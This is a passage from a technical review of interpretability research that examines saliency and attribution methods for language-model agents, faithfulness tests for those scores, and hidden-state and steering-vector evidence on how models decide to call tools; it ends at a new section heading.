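Aissi and colleagues used Inseq to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to an agent's choice of action before and after reinforcement learning. Their main figure covers the 78-million-parameter Flan-T5 in the household game TWC-Medium. For each situation, they calculated integrated gradients for the probability of the model's most likely action. The situations came from games played by the agent trained on P0, and situations from other sources gave similar results. They then discarded the 5% of tokens with the highest scores in each prompt part, to reduce noise from irrelevant tokens, and combined the rest into one score per part.

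Before training, the inventory had the highest saliency under P1, and the possible actions had the highest under P0 and P2. After training on P0, the goal had higher saliency than the possible actions under P0, while different parts stood out under the other prompt formulations. The saliency maps of agents trained only on P1, P2 or P3 also varied with the formulation.

Aissi and colleagues suggest that the untrained model had similar maps under P0 and P2 because both list the prompt parts in the same order. This is plausible, but P3 also follows that order after its introduction, and they don't say whether its map was similar. P1 moves the inventory from the end of the prompt to just after the goal, so the inventory's high score there could come from its content or its position. An experimenter could separate these by testing the inventory in each position, then repeating the test with a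 meaningless sentence of the same length. If the meaningless sentence also scored high just after the goal, position would be the more likely explanation.

The higher score for the goal after training doesn't show that the agent learned to follow instructions. The goal, "clean the Kitchen", gives no reason to take the mug before the bottle, since both are out of place. Changing the goal, as Fei and colleagues did with robots, would be a more direct test.

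The 5% filter may also have affected the results. In the kitchen prompt, 5% of the observation is about three words, which could be the ones that identify the mug and the table. In the four-word inventory, 5% is less than one word, so the filter would remove either nothing or a quarter of the text, depending on how the researchers rounded. They also don't report their baseline, or whether they summed or averaged the scores within each part. The made-up kitchen scores above show that the choice between summing and averaging alone can change which part ranks first.

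Another problem is that the two models' maps may explain different actions. For example, the untrained agent may prefer to close the oven, while the trained one prefers to take the mug. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that avoids this by calculating scores for the same response in both models. For the kitchen agent, that would mean calculating scores for the mug action before and after training, even if the untrained agent would not have chosen it.

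Researchers can also ask why an agent chose one action over another. Sarti and colleagues' toolkit can calculate scores for the difference between two probabilities, such as the probability of taking the mug minus that of taking the bottle. A word that raises both probabilities equally then has little effect on the difference. This would help with household games, where a word such as "kitchen" may make several actions more likely.

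Aissi and colleagues show the saliency scores as coloured maps without a table of values, so readers can't tell how large the differences are or how much they vary between training runs. If agents trained with different random seeds succeeded equally often but had very different maps, a difference between the maps before and after training would be weak evidence about the effect of training. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend a similar control, checking whether a change in the explanation is specific to the training under study or also appears with ordinary drift.

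### Even success with uneven focus

After training on all four prompt formulations, the 78M agent succeeded about equally often with each, averaging 88% in TWC-Medium. A chi-squared test found no significant difference between formulations (p = 0.99). Its saliency maps still varied between them, which Aissi and colleagues take as evidence that the model continues to process the formulations differently. That seems right, but the differences evidently didn't make its success rate uneven across these four.

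One reason is that the prompt repeats information. The mug on the dining table appears in both the observation and the list of actions. An agent could rely mainly on the list under P0 and mainly on the observation under P1, and still take the mug in both cases. Similarly, any mixture of features worked in Song and colleagues' control problem.

Success depends on whether the agent reaches its goal, while saliency depends on the probability of a single action. If the mug action has a probability of 0.6 under one formulation and 0.9 under another, the agent can prefer it in both cases, but the saliency scores divide up different totals. Two agents may also take different routes to the same goal. Under P2, the result may depend on whether the tags count as part of each section, particularly if the researchers averaged the scores.

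Uneven focus alone therefore can't explain prompt overfitting. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that an explanation of a change in behaviour should give less weight to differences that are also present when behaviour is stable. By this standard, the four-formulation agent weakens the case that differences in focus cause the drops in success, because it has similar differences without the drops. Aissi and colleagues also tried a training method that brings the model's internal representations of the formulations closer together. This made the maps more alike, but because the method changes both representations and focus, we can't tell from it which of them matters.

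Uneven focus could still cause problems under new conditions. If an agent relies on the action list under one prompt formulation and on the observation under another, an error in the observation would mislead it only under the second. This difference would not show up in success rates on error-free prompts.

### Instruction words before and after instruction tuning

Wu and colleagues had already used gradients in 2023 to study instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of prompts and good responses. They compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of it. Both were ordinary assistants rather than agents. The researchers marked the instruction sentences in each prompt by hand and measured how broadly each prompt token influenced the response.

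They started with gradient × input for every pair of prompt token and response token. For each response token, they rescaled the scores so that the highest was 10, then set scores of 7 or below to zero. If s₁ to s_M are a prompt token's remaining scores over the M tokens of the response, its importance density is

density = (s₁ + … + s_M) / (s₁⁴ + … + s_M⁴)^(1/4)

A prompt token that scores 10 for a single response token has a density of 10/10 = 1. One that scores 10 for sixteen response tokens has a density of 160/20 = 8. The measure therefore rewards influence that continues throughout the response. (The paper describes it as favouring a higher peak when the total is equal, but with the fourth power it favours a more even spread.) After a further normalisation, the average densities of the instruction words were as follows:

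| Set of prompts | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model recognise instruction words and keep using them as it writes. On Self-Instruct and LIMA, LLaMA's average score is close to Vicuna's for responses that did not follow the instruction, so the gap between the models might only reflect how often each one follows the instruction. Comparing only cases where both models followed it would show whether tuning has any further effect. Each model also wrote its own response, so the scores come from different texts, as they may in Aissi and colleagues' maps.

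Position also affected these scores. In both models, words near the beginning and end of a sentence had higher densities than words in the middle, and the difference was smaller after tuning. Wu and colleagues argue that position can't fully explain their results. Its effect is another reason to vary the position of each part of an agent's prompt before attributing a high score to that part's content.

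Two of their examples show how the measure can mislead. In one, Vicuna successfully rewrote a wordy sentence, but the only instruction words with lasting influence were the first three, "The sentence you", not the verb "Rewrite". The template labels "Input:" and "Output:" also had broad influence, although they didn't state the task. In the other, Vicuna kept repeating a question about automation instead of answering it. The question's words had high density because the model was copying them, so it would be wrong to take the high density as a sign that the model was following the instruction.

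### Later findings

Later studies suggest that instruction tuning largely brings out abilities a model already has. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes two from 2024. Lin and colleagues found that tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, while the knowledge came from the original model. Ren and colleagues concluded that tuning connects instructions with existing knowledge and adds little new knowledge.

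*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained models on responses without the instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. Models trained on a narrow set of instructions and responses, such as requests for poems, also followed unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe. Vicuna's higher scores for instruction words therefore needn't mean that tuning taught the model to recognise such words. Tuning may instead have made the model more likely to give the kind of response for which those words matter.

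Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* that existing saliency methods, including gradient methods, either fit poorly with how models generate text or assume too much linearity. Their alternative tracks how the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary change across the prompt. They used it to find and alter the words that made a response toxic or changed its sentiment.

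Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked agents during training on household tasks, science experiments and tool calls. The agents normally write out their reasoning before acting, and the researchers compared those actions with the ones the same models chose when made to act immediately. Both kinds of action improved at about the same rate, so the advantage of reasoning first stayed roughly constant. The prompt also received a larger share of the gradient of the training loss on the action tokens than the reasoning did. This gradient describes where the training signal went, which is different from how much the trained agent's choice depends on each part.

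A behavioural test supports the idea that the agents came to rely more on the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action, and versions from later in training were more likely to take the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. On datasets with relatively short prompts, agreement between the actions chosen with and without reasoning rose little during training, which fits their view that long prompts encourage this reliance. But they treat the prompt as a single block, so their results don't show whether the agents relied more on the goal, the latest observation or the record of earlier steps.

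## Tests of whether attribution scores can be trusted

An attribution method gives every token a score whatever the model has learned, and people can usually think of a reason for the highest-scoring words. In the kitchen agent's saliency maps, the goal scored higher after training, which seems to show that the agent learned to read its goal, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this. Tests of faithfulness compare the scores with something that doesn't depend on the reader, such as what happens when the input changes, or how the same method scores a network that has learned nothing.

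### Early tests on game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed papers that used saliency maps to explain agents playing Atari games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated a high-scoring area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such explanations by changing the game. One concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The explanation was that the agent aims at tunnels, because saliency is high where it has opened one through the wall. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency fell as the tunnel moved left and rose as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The high scores therefore depended heavily on where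 the tunnel was on the screen.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the agent depended on the display in some way. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27. In another test, moving enemies closer to the player had almost no effect on their saliency, although the saliency maps had seemed to show that nearby enemies mattered more.

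Atrey and colleagues studied agents that read pixels, and none of their three kinds of saliency map used integrated gradients, so their results don't carry over directly to prompts. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. They recommend that researchers state what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

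### Identical scores from models that behave differently

Some of the trouble is mathematical. Integrated gradients are complete, so with a single input the score must equal the change in output from the baseline. Take two made-up models with a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1:

| Input | 0 (baseline) | 0.8 | 1 (real input) | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
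| Output of model B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Any complete method gives the input a score of 0.5 in both models. But a small increase in the input raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. A third model could be flat around 1 and still get the same score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model's output responds to small changes in a certain input. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting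 that there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Like the table, the proof keeps the model's behavior fixed near the real input and changes it farther away to give the score any chosen value. This requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which neural networks usually are.

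The guarantee concerns the worst case, and a trained language model is not an arbitrary function, so its scores could still be informative. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with ordinary trained networks, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at deciding whether to raise or lower an input and at finding inputs that affect the output. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. The researchers advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs, which for an agent means changing the prompt and observing the action.

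*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. The agent studies calculate token scores first and then combine them into scores for prompt parts, so the result for groups scored directly may not apply to them.

### Planted irrelevant text

If experimenters write a prompt in which only a few words matter, they know where the credit should go. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated passage and asked for the password at the end. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then calculated every prompt token's score for the answer "Yin". Their measure is

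hit ratio = score of the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question / total score

The system prompt is the general instruction at the start. A hit ratio of 100% would mean that the unrelated passage got no credit.

Their main comparison covers six existing methods, two of which use gradients. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and TDD is Feng and colleagues' alternative to gradient methods. AtMan suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect, while AT2 learns from ablations how much weight to give each attention head. The table gives the hit ratios for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the hidden sentence. The first row gives the hit ratio if every token had the same score.

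| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 9.2% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimization (new) | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

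At 10,000 tokens, every existing method gave more than 94% of the credit to irrelevant text. Much of it went to common words such as "the" and "of" and to the ends of sentences.

The hit ratios fell because longer prompts contained much more filler, not because the methods became worse at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. At 10,000 tokens, the relevant text was 0.72% of the prompt and received 5.59% of AT2's total score. Its average token therefore scored about eight times as high as the average filler token, compared with about three times at 1,000 tokens. With gradient × input, the average relevant token scored only about 2 times as high as the average filler token at 1,000 tokens and 2.5 times as high at 10,000. On Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens, gradient × input gave the relevant text 1.68% of the total score, less than the 1.88% it would have received if every token had scored the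 same.

A second experiment also suggests that the rankings are more useful than the totals. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 79.3% for gradient × input and 45.5% for the uninformed baseline. With 95% deleted, it was 9.8% for gradient × input and 36.2% for AT2. These scores are therefore somewhat useful for finding unimportant text, but adding them up by prompt part is risky because a long observation can have a large total from words that contribute nothing.

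The proposed repair, attention bias optimization, adds an adjustable number αᵢ to the attention that the network pays to token i, using the same number in every layer. It then searches for the values that minimise

loss = −log P(answer | prompt, α) + λ × [σ(α₁) + … + σ(αₙ)]

The first term rewards biases that make the answer more probable. In the second, σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large biases. The final biases are the scores. This method did best at every length, but at 10,000 tokens it still gave about 85% of the credit to filler. The search takes 50 to 200 steps per prompt, and its results can vary between runs.

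It also measures something slightly different from the other methods. In one experiment, the prompt contained three contradictory passwords and the model chose the first, "Yin". Increasing attention to the second message raised the probability of its password, "Vin", from about 14% to about 40% and changed the answer. So the second message could control the output, even though the unmodified model hadn't followed it. A high bias score may likewise identify text that would make an action more probable if the agent paid more attention to it, even if the agent hadn't relied on it.

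The planted-text test did not include integrated gradients, the method used to make the agent maps. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a related check for that method, which puts irrelevant text before a question and counts how often the first token gets the highest score. If the first token scores highly regardless of its meaning, whichever part of an agent's prompt comes first will look more important. Prompt formulation P0 starts with the possible actions, and P1 starts with the goal.

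### Networks without training and text without order

To attribute a pattern to fine-tuning, researchers have to show that it is absent without fine-tuning. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, did this for a language model that predicts how a person would rate a film from a description of their tastes. They used gradients to score the words in the descriptions, then repeated the analysis on three controls: the pretrained model before fine-tuning, the same architecture with random weights, and the fine-tuned model reading the descriptions with their words shuffled.

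| Condition | Average score of genre words ÷ other words | Correlation with the fine-tuned model | Shared words in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.546 | – | – |
| Pretrained only | 0.381 | 0.452 | 11 |
| Random weights | 1.169 | 0.229 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled words | 1.121 | 0.807 | 10 |

Genre words such as "romance" scored about half as much as other words, though they should have scored highly if fine-tuning had taught the model to look for tastes in film. None reached the top 20, which included "widescreen", "however" and "levity". Rarer words tended to score higher. Eleven of the top 20 words also appeared in the random network's top 20, and scores on shuffled text correlated at 0.807 with the original scores. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore declined to interpret the maps as an effect of fine-tuning.

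Their caution is justified, but the individual controls are weaker than they look. The overlap of 11 words between the top-20 lists may be close to chance. The study reports a correlation of −0.320 between score and word frequency with a p-value of 0.027, which implies a sample of about 48 words. If both lists came from the same 48 words, two unrelated rankings would share about eight. The random network's overall correlation with the fine-tuned model was also only 0.229, so it did not reproduce most of the pattern.

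The similar scores on shuffled text could also mean that the model ignores word order, in which case even a perfect attribution method should produce them. The behavioural evidence is clearer. Changing a description from romantic comedies to crime thrillers raised the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films by 0.059, 0.066 and 0.086, with no significant difference between the genres. A map that highlighted the genre words would have suggested a preference that barely showed in the model's ratings.

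*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image models: replacing the network's weights with random values, and retraining the network on data with shuffled labels. The scores should change in both cases. Passing these checks is necessary but doesn't prove the scores are useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives, because attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

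Tests of attribution scores need a separate control for word rarity. *TAME* (2026) examines which words in harmful medical training examples most affect a model's later behaviour. Overconfident words such as "perfectly" and "unnecessary" scored highly, but the scores also correlated at 0.68 with how unexpected each word was. In the Qwen model, rarity largely explained the apparent importance of overconfident wording. Scores for an agent's prompt could have the same problem, since an object's name is usually rarer than the words of a standard instruction.

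### Subtracting the scores of two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. To study what training changed, Ciaperoni and colleagues calculate the attribution difference of each token t:

difference(t) = score after training(t) − score before training(t)

The main example is a small Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. After fine-tuning, the share of answers recommending immediate care in urgent cases fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. For one prompt, "headache" had the highest attribution score in the fine-tuned model, but the score of "mild" had increased the most. Scores from the fine-tuned model alone would not have shown this, because a word's score may already have been high before fine-tuning.

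Subtracting scores makes sense only if they are on the same scale, and raw gradients usually aren't. Suppose training doubled every number in the token embeddings and halved the weights that read them. The model would behave exactly as before, but its gradients with respect to the embeddings would be half as large. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding cancels this effect, but it doesn't correct for the way gradients shrink when an action becomes nearly certain.

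Integrated gradients have a clearer scale, since they add up to a change in probability. But if training changes the total, a part's score can rise while its share falls, as in these made-up numbers:

| | Score before | Score after | Difference | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 | 40% | 30% |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.12 | 0.42 | +0.30 | 60% | 70% |

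The goal contributes more probability after training, but a smaller fraction of the total. Which result to report depends on the question. Mamie and van den Bergh avoided the problem of scale by dividing the average score of genre words by that of other words within each model. But a ratio such as a share of the total becomes meaningless when positive and negative scores nearly cancel out, because the total is then close to zero.

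Ciaperoni and colleagues say a result should hold across rewordings of the prompt and across training runs with different random seeds. They also ask for a placebo, which is a model given the same kind of fine-tuning on data that shouldn't cause the behaviour. Their own attribution example meets only some of these requirements. The attribution score for "Mild" increased the most in all three training runs, but they report the rewording check for a comparison of the model's internal layers, not for the token scores, and they give no token scores for the placebo. They describe the attribution difference as correlational.

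Another of their experiments shows how a placebo can change a conclusion. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of urgent cases significantly increased recommendations for immediate care from the original Llama 3.1 model, but not from the model trained on bad medical advice. A placebo model trained on creative writing did not respond significantly either, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was indistinguishable from zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the medical training in particular removed the effect. It also doesn't establish that creative-writing training reduced the effect, because the placebo's confidence interval (−4.3 to 12.9 percentage points) overlaps with the original model's (2.2 to 17.2).

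### Prompts with holes in them

Deleting a piece of text and seeing whether the agent's action changes is a simple check on that text's saliency score, but the shortened prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training. Atrey and colleagues raise this objection to saliency methods that blur or mask part of a game's screen, because the game could never produce such an image and the network has no well-defined response to it. If an agent's action changes after someone deletes the inventory from its prompt, the agent may have needed the information, or the missing section may have confused it.

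The deletion experiment by Zhang and colleagues also has this problem. Removing 95% of a prompt's tokens leaves fragments that no one would write, so the remaining accuracy depends partly on how well the model handles broken text. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline have a similar problem.

One remedy is to replace text instead of deleting it. Changing "You are carrying nothing" to "You are carrying a clean mug" keeps the template intact, but if the observation still places that mug on the dining table, the prompt contradicts itself. Atrey and colleagues avoided contradictions by changing the state of the game and having the game render the new screen. In a text game, this would mean moving the mug and generating a new prompt from the template. The observation and the action list would then both change, so the experiment could show that the mug's location matters but not which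 of the two the agent read it from. An experimenter has to choose between natural prompts that change several parts together and isolated changes that make the prompt unnatural.

Comparing several imperfect changes to the prompt can help. If deleting the goal, replacing it with a different goal and replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length all reduce the probability of an action by a similar amount, the gap left by deletion is probably not the cause. Deleting a section that can't matter to the action gives an estimate of how much the gap itself affects the probability. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning needs this control for both versions.

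### Which tests the agent study ran

Aissi and colleagues provide the main saliency evidence on agents before and after reinforcement learning. Their study predates most of these tests, and they report few of them:

| Test | Reported for the agent saliency maps? | Closest thing in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Planted irrelevant text | No | Discarded the top 5% of tokens in each prompt part |
| Random weights | No | Maps of the pretrained model |
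| Shuffled words | No | Prompt formulations with the parts in a different order |
| Attribution difference | No | Maps from before and after training, side by side |
| Different random seeds | No | Five training runs, without separate maps |
| Reworded prompts | Yes | Maps for four prompt formulations |
| Placebo training | No | Agents trained on other prompt formulations |

The only check was on reworded prompts. When the agent trained on P0 was given the other formulations, parts of the prompt other than the goal stood out. This is evidence against a general claim about the goal, so the maps suggest at most that training increased the goal's influence in the P0 template.

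The 5% filter is also a reason to doubt the scores. It was meant to reduce noise from irrelevant tokens, which suggests that such tokens had some of the highest scores. In a planted-text test, this would count as an error. Removing the most extreme scores makes the maps easier to read but doesn't show that the remaining scores are accurate.

The figure of more than 90% misattribution doesn't apply directly to these maps, because Zhang and colleagues tested other methods on text much longer than the kitchen prompt, which has fewer than 100 words. The figure is more relevant to agents that use tools and keep a long history in the prompt.

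The missing controls would take few resources to run on the kitchen agent. Its observation already contains an irrelevant remark about leaning on a secret button, so researchers could measure that remark's attribution score before any filtering. They could also compute scores for a copy of the 78-million-parameter model with random weights, which would need no training. As a placebo, they could train the agent for the same number of steps with rewards unrelated to the goal and check whether the goal's score still rises under P0.

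## Evidence from inside the model: hidden states, attention and tool-call signals

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, called the token's hidden state. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's final hidden state. Everything an agent uses from its prompt passes through these states, so researchers can search them for traces of the goal, the tools or the template. They can also overwrite a state partway through the computation and see whether the action changes. Overwriting gives stronger evidence of what drives the action, because a network may hold information that it never uses.

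### Similarity between hidden states

Aissi and colleagues tested whether their agents' hidden states depend more on the situation or on the template. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If z(P, s) is the hidden state for situation s under prompt formulation P, then

within(P) = average of cos(z(P, s), z(P, s′)) over pairs of different situations

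between(P, Q) = average of cos(z(P, s), z(Q, s)) over all situations

If the states depended on the situation alone, the between-formulation similarity would be 1. The table gives the averages for the household game TWC-Medium.

| Model | Within: untrained | Within: trained on P0 | Within: trained on all four | Between: untrained | Between: trained on P0 | Between: trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
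| Flan-T5 78M | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.371 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.470 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.552 | 0.539 | 0.501 |

By this measure, two different kitchens described in the same template look almost identical, and far more alike than one kitchen described in two templates. The paper's text reports between-formulation values consistently below 0.5, but GPT-Neo's range from 0.50 to 0.55.

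The hidden states were already grouped by template before training, and ordinary training barely changed this. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the models capture more about the formulation than about the content, and see this as further evidence of prompt overfitting. However, the 780M model's success became uneven across formulations after training on P0 but not after training on all four, while its between-formulation similarity was between 0.46 and 0.47 in both cases. The similarity alone therefore can't explain the difference. At most, the grouping may make it easier for an agent to learn something under one template that doesn't carry over to the others.

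Similar hidden states can also lead to different actions, and different states can lead to the same action. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, and the agent takes the mug if the third is positive and the bottle if it is negative.

| Situation | State under P0 | State under P2 |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is the right choice | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 10, 1) |
| The bottle is the right choice | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 10, −1) |

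The similarity is 0.98 within each formulation and 0.01 between them, yet this agent is always right. Real agents must also rely on such small differences, since the trained Flan-T5 models succeeded in over 90% of episodes under P0 although their states were 99% similar. Subtracting each template's average state before comparing would remove the large numbers in this example, and the similarity between formulations would then be 1.

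Higher similarity doesn't clearly go with higher success either. After training on P0, the 78M model's states under P0 were closest to those under the prose of P3 (0.448) and furthest from those under the tags of P2 (0.310). Yet P3 lowered success by more than 30 percentage points for at least one model in this game.

### Reading a tool choice before the call

A classifier can often predict from a model's hidden states whether a request needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained one on the last prompt token's hidden states from every layer. Across six models, it scored a request that needed a tool higher than one that didn't in 89 to 96% of comparisons. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used a smaller set of features extracted from the hidden states and classified 75% of steps correctly for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma.

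These results don't show that the model has made a decision, because the hidden states also contain the meaning of the request. A classifier could use that meaning alone to predict that a request for today's weather needs a tool. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested this for the choice between tools. They averaged the hidden states of two or three example requests for each tool to get a "tool vector", then matched each new request to the closest vector. A separate sentence encoder, given only the request, identified the right tool about as well.

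They then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. A method that used only the request's meaning couldn't tell which answer went with which order. For Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the other answer 75 times, so it held some information about the model's own choice. For Qwen 3 4B the count was 76 to 76. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 92 to 80, which didn't pass the test they had fixed in advance.

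Wu and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. The original Gemma and Llama models rarely wrote the correct tool call, but the right tool could still be identified from their hidden states. Tool vectors from the original Gemma 3 4B kept 78 to 93% of their accuracy in the middle layers when used in the tuned version, and vice versa. This fits the view that tuning largely teaches a model to act on information it already has. But the sentence encoder had the same information, so the original models may have represented only what the request was about.

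Changing the hidden states gives clearer evidence. Wu and colleagues subtracted one tool's vector from another's and added the difference to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In eight tuned models, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56 to 78% of pairs. Random changes of the same size switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. At the last layer, the method did no better than forcing the first token of the new tool's name. For example, it couldn't switch a call from "get_weather" to "get_news" there, because both names start with the same token. In the middle layers, it switched more calls than a change that only made the new name more likely, so the states there contribute to the choice of tool before the model selects a name.

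### The default towards calling a tool

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied the earlier decision of whether to call a tool at all. They used pairs of programming prompts that differ in a single verb. One request might begin "Save the function body in solve.py" and the other "Explore the function body in solve.py". Both prompts include the same tool for writing files. Execution verbs such as "write" and "build" lead to a tool call, and analysis verbs such as "discuss" and "study" lead to an ordinary reply. In Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, every tool call opens with a special marker, so the first token of the response shows whether the model has decided to call a tool.

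The researchers copied hidden states from the run with the execution verb into the run with the analysis verb. In early layers, this affected the decision only when they copied the state at the verb, and in later layers only when they copied it at the end of the prompt. At layer 24, copying the state of the last prompt token made the model call a tool for every analysis request. They averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector". On 200 other pairs, adding this vector to the state produced a tool call for every analysis request, and subtracting it prevented all tool calls for execution requests.

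The vector also worked on prompts unlike those used to find it. In simulated telecom conversations with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history, subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length prevented 1.5% of calls when subtracted and turned no text replies into calls when added.

Gong and colleagues next removed parts of the scaffold, their name for everything in the prompt except the user's request. They measured the average probability that the model started a tool call for analysis verbs and for neutral verbs such as "handle" and "consider".

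| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Without the tool's description | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Tool's description replaced by neutral text of equal length | 73.1% | 15.5% |
| Without the instructions on how to format a call | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Only the instructions on how to format a call | 100.0% | 99.5% |

With the formatting instructions alone, the model almost always opened a call, even though it had no tool. Adding the tool's description made the model respond more to the verb. Gong and colleagues conclude that the scaffold makes the model call a tool by default. This default applies only when the user gives the model a task, since empty messages, greetings and unrelated questions led to no calls.

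This result is partly due to the measurement. The formatting instructions contain the marker that opens a tool call, and the model is unlikely to write that marker without them. The near-zero probabilities therefore don't show that the model had lost its tendency to use tools, because it might have tried to call them in another format.

The effect of a verb also depends on the available tool. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the tool was "write_file" and in 100% when it was "submit_review". "Write" led to a call in 100% of cases with "write_file" and 34% with "submit_review". The model may have understood that submitting a review is a way of acting on the request, or it may only have matched the word "review" to the tool's name. Renaming the tool would help to separate these explanations.

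### How analysis verbs suppress a call

The tool-call vector is a difference between two states, so it could arise because execution verbs push the model towards a call or because analysis verbs push it away from one. To test this, Gong and colleagues broke down the changes that layers 20 to 23 make to the hidden state into 655,360 features. Each feature becomes active on certain kinds of text and shifts the state in a fixed direction. Features that were more active after analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active after execution verbs. One of the analysis-verb features responds most strongly to prompts with "discuss" and "explore", and shifts the state towards words such as "none" and "nothing".

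Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features raised the rate of tool calls after analysis verbs from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five features therefore suppress some calls, but switching them off closed only about 9% of the gap between the two kinds of request along the tool-call vector, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere in the network.

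The researchers repeated the main tests on seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. In every model, features linked to analysis verbs contributed more, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. Control over calls was weaker in Granite-3.3-8B. On requests that implied a need for a tool without using an action verb, subtracting the vector prevented 35.5% of its calls, compared with 93.1% for Qwen3-8B.

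Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the perfect contrast between verbs doesn't show how often one word changes the decision in ordinary use. They also didn't test the models before they were trained on tool calls. That training teaches models to write the marker, so it probably contributes to the default, but the experiments can't show when the default or its suppression developed.

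### When attention weights predict influence

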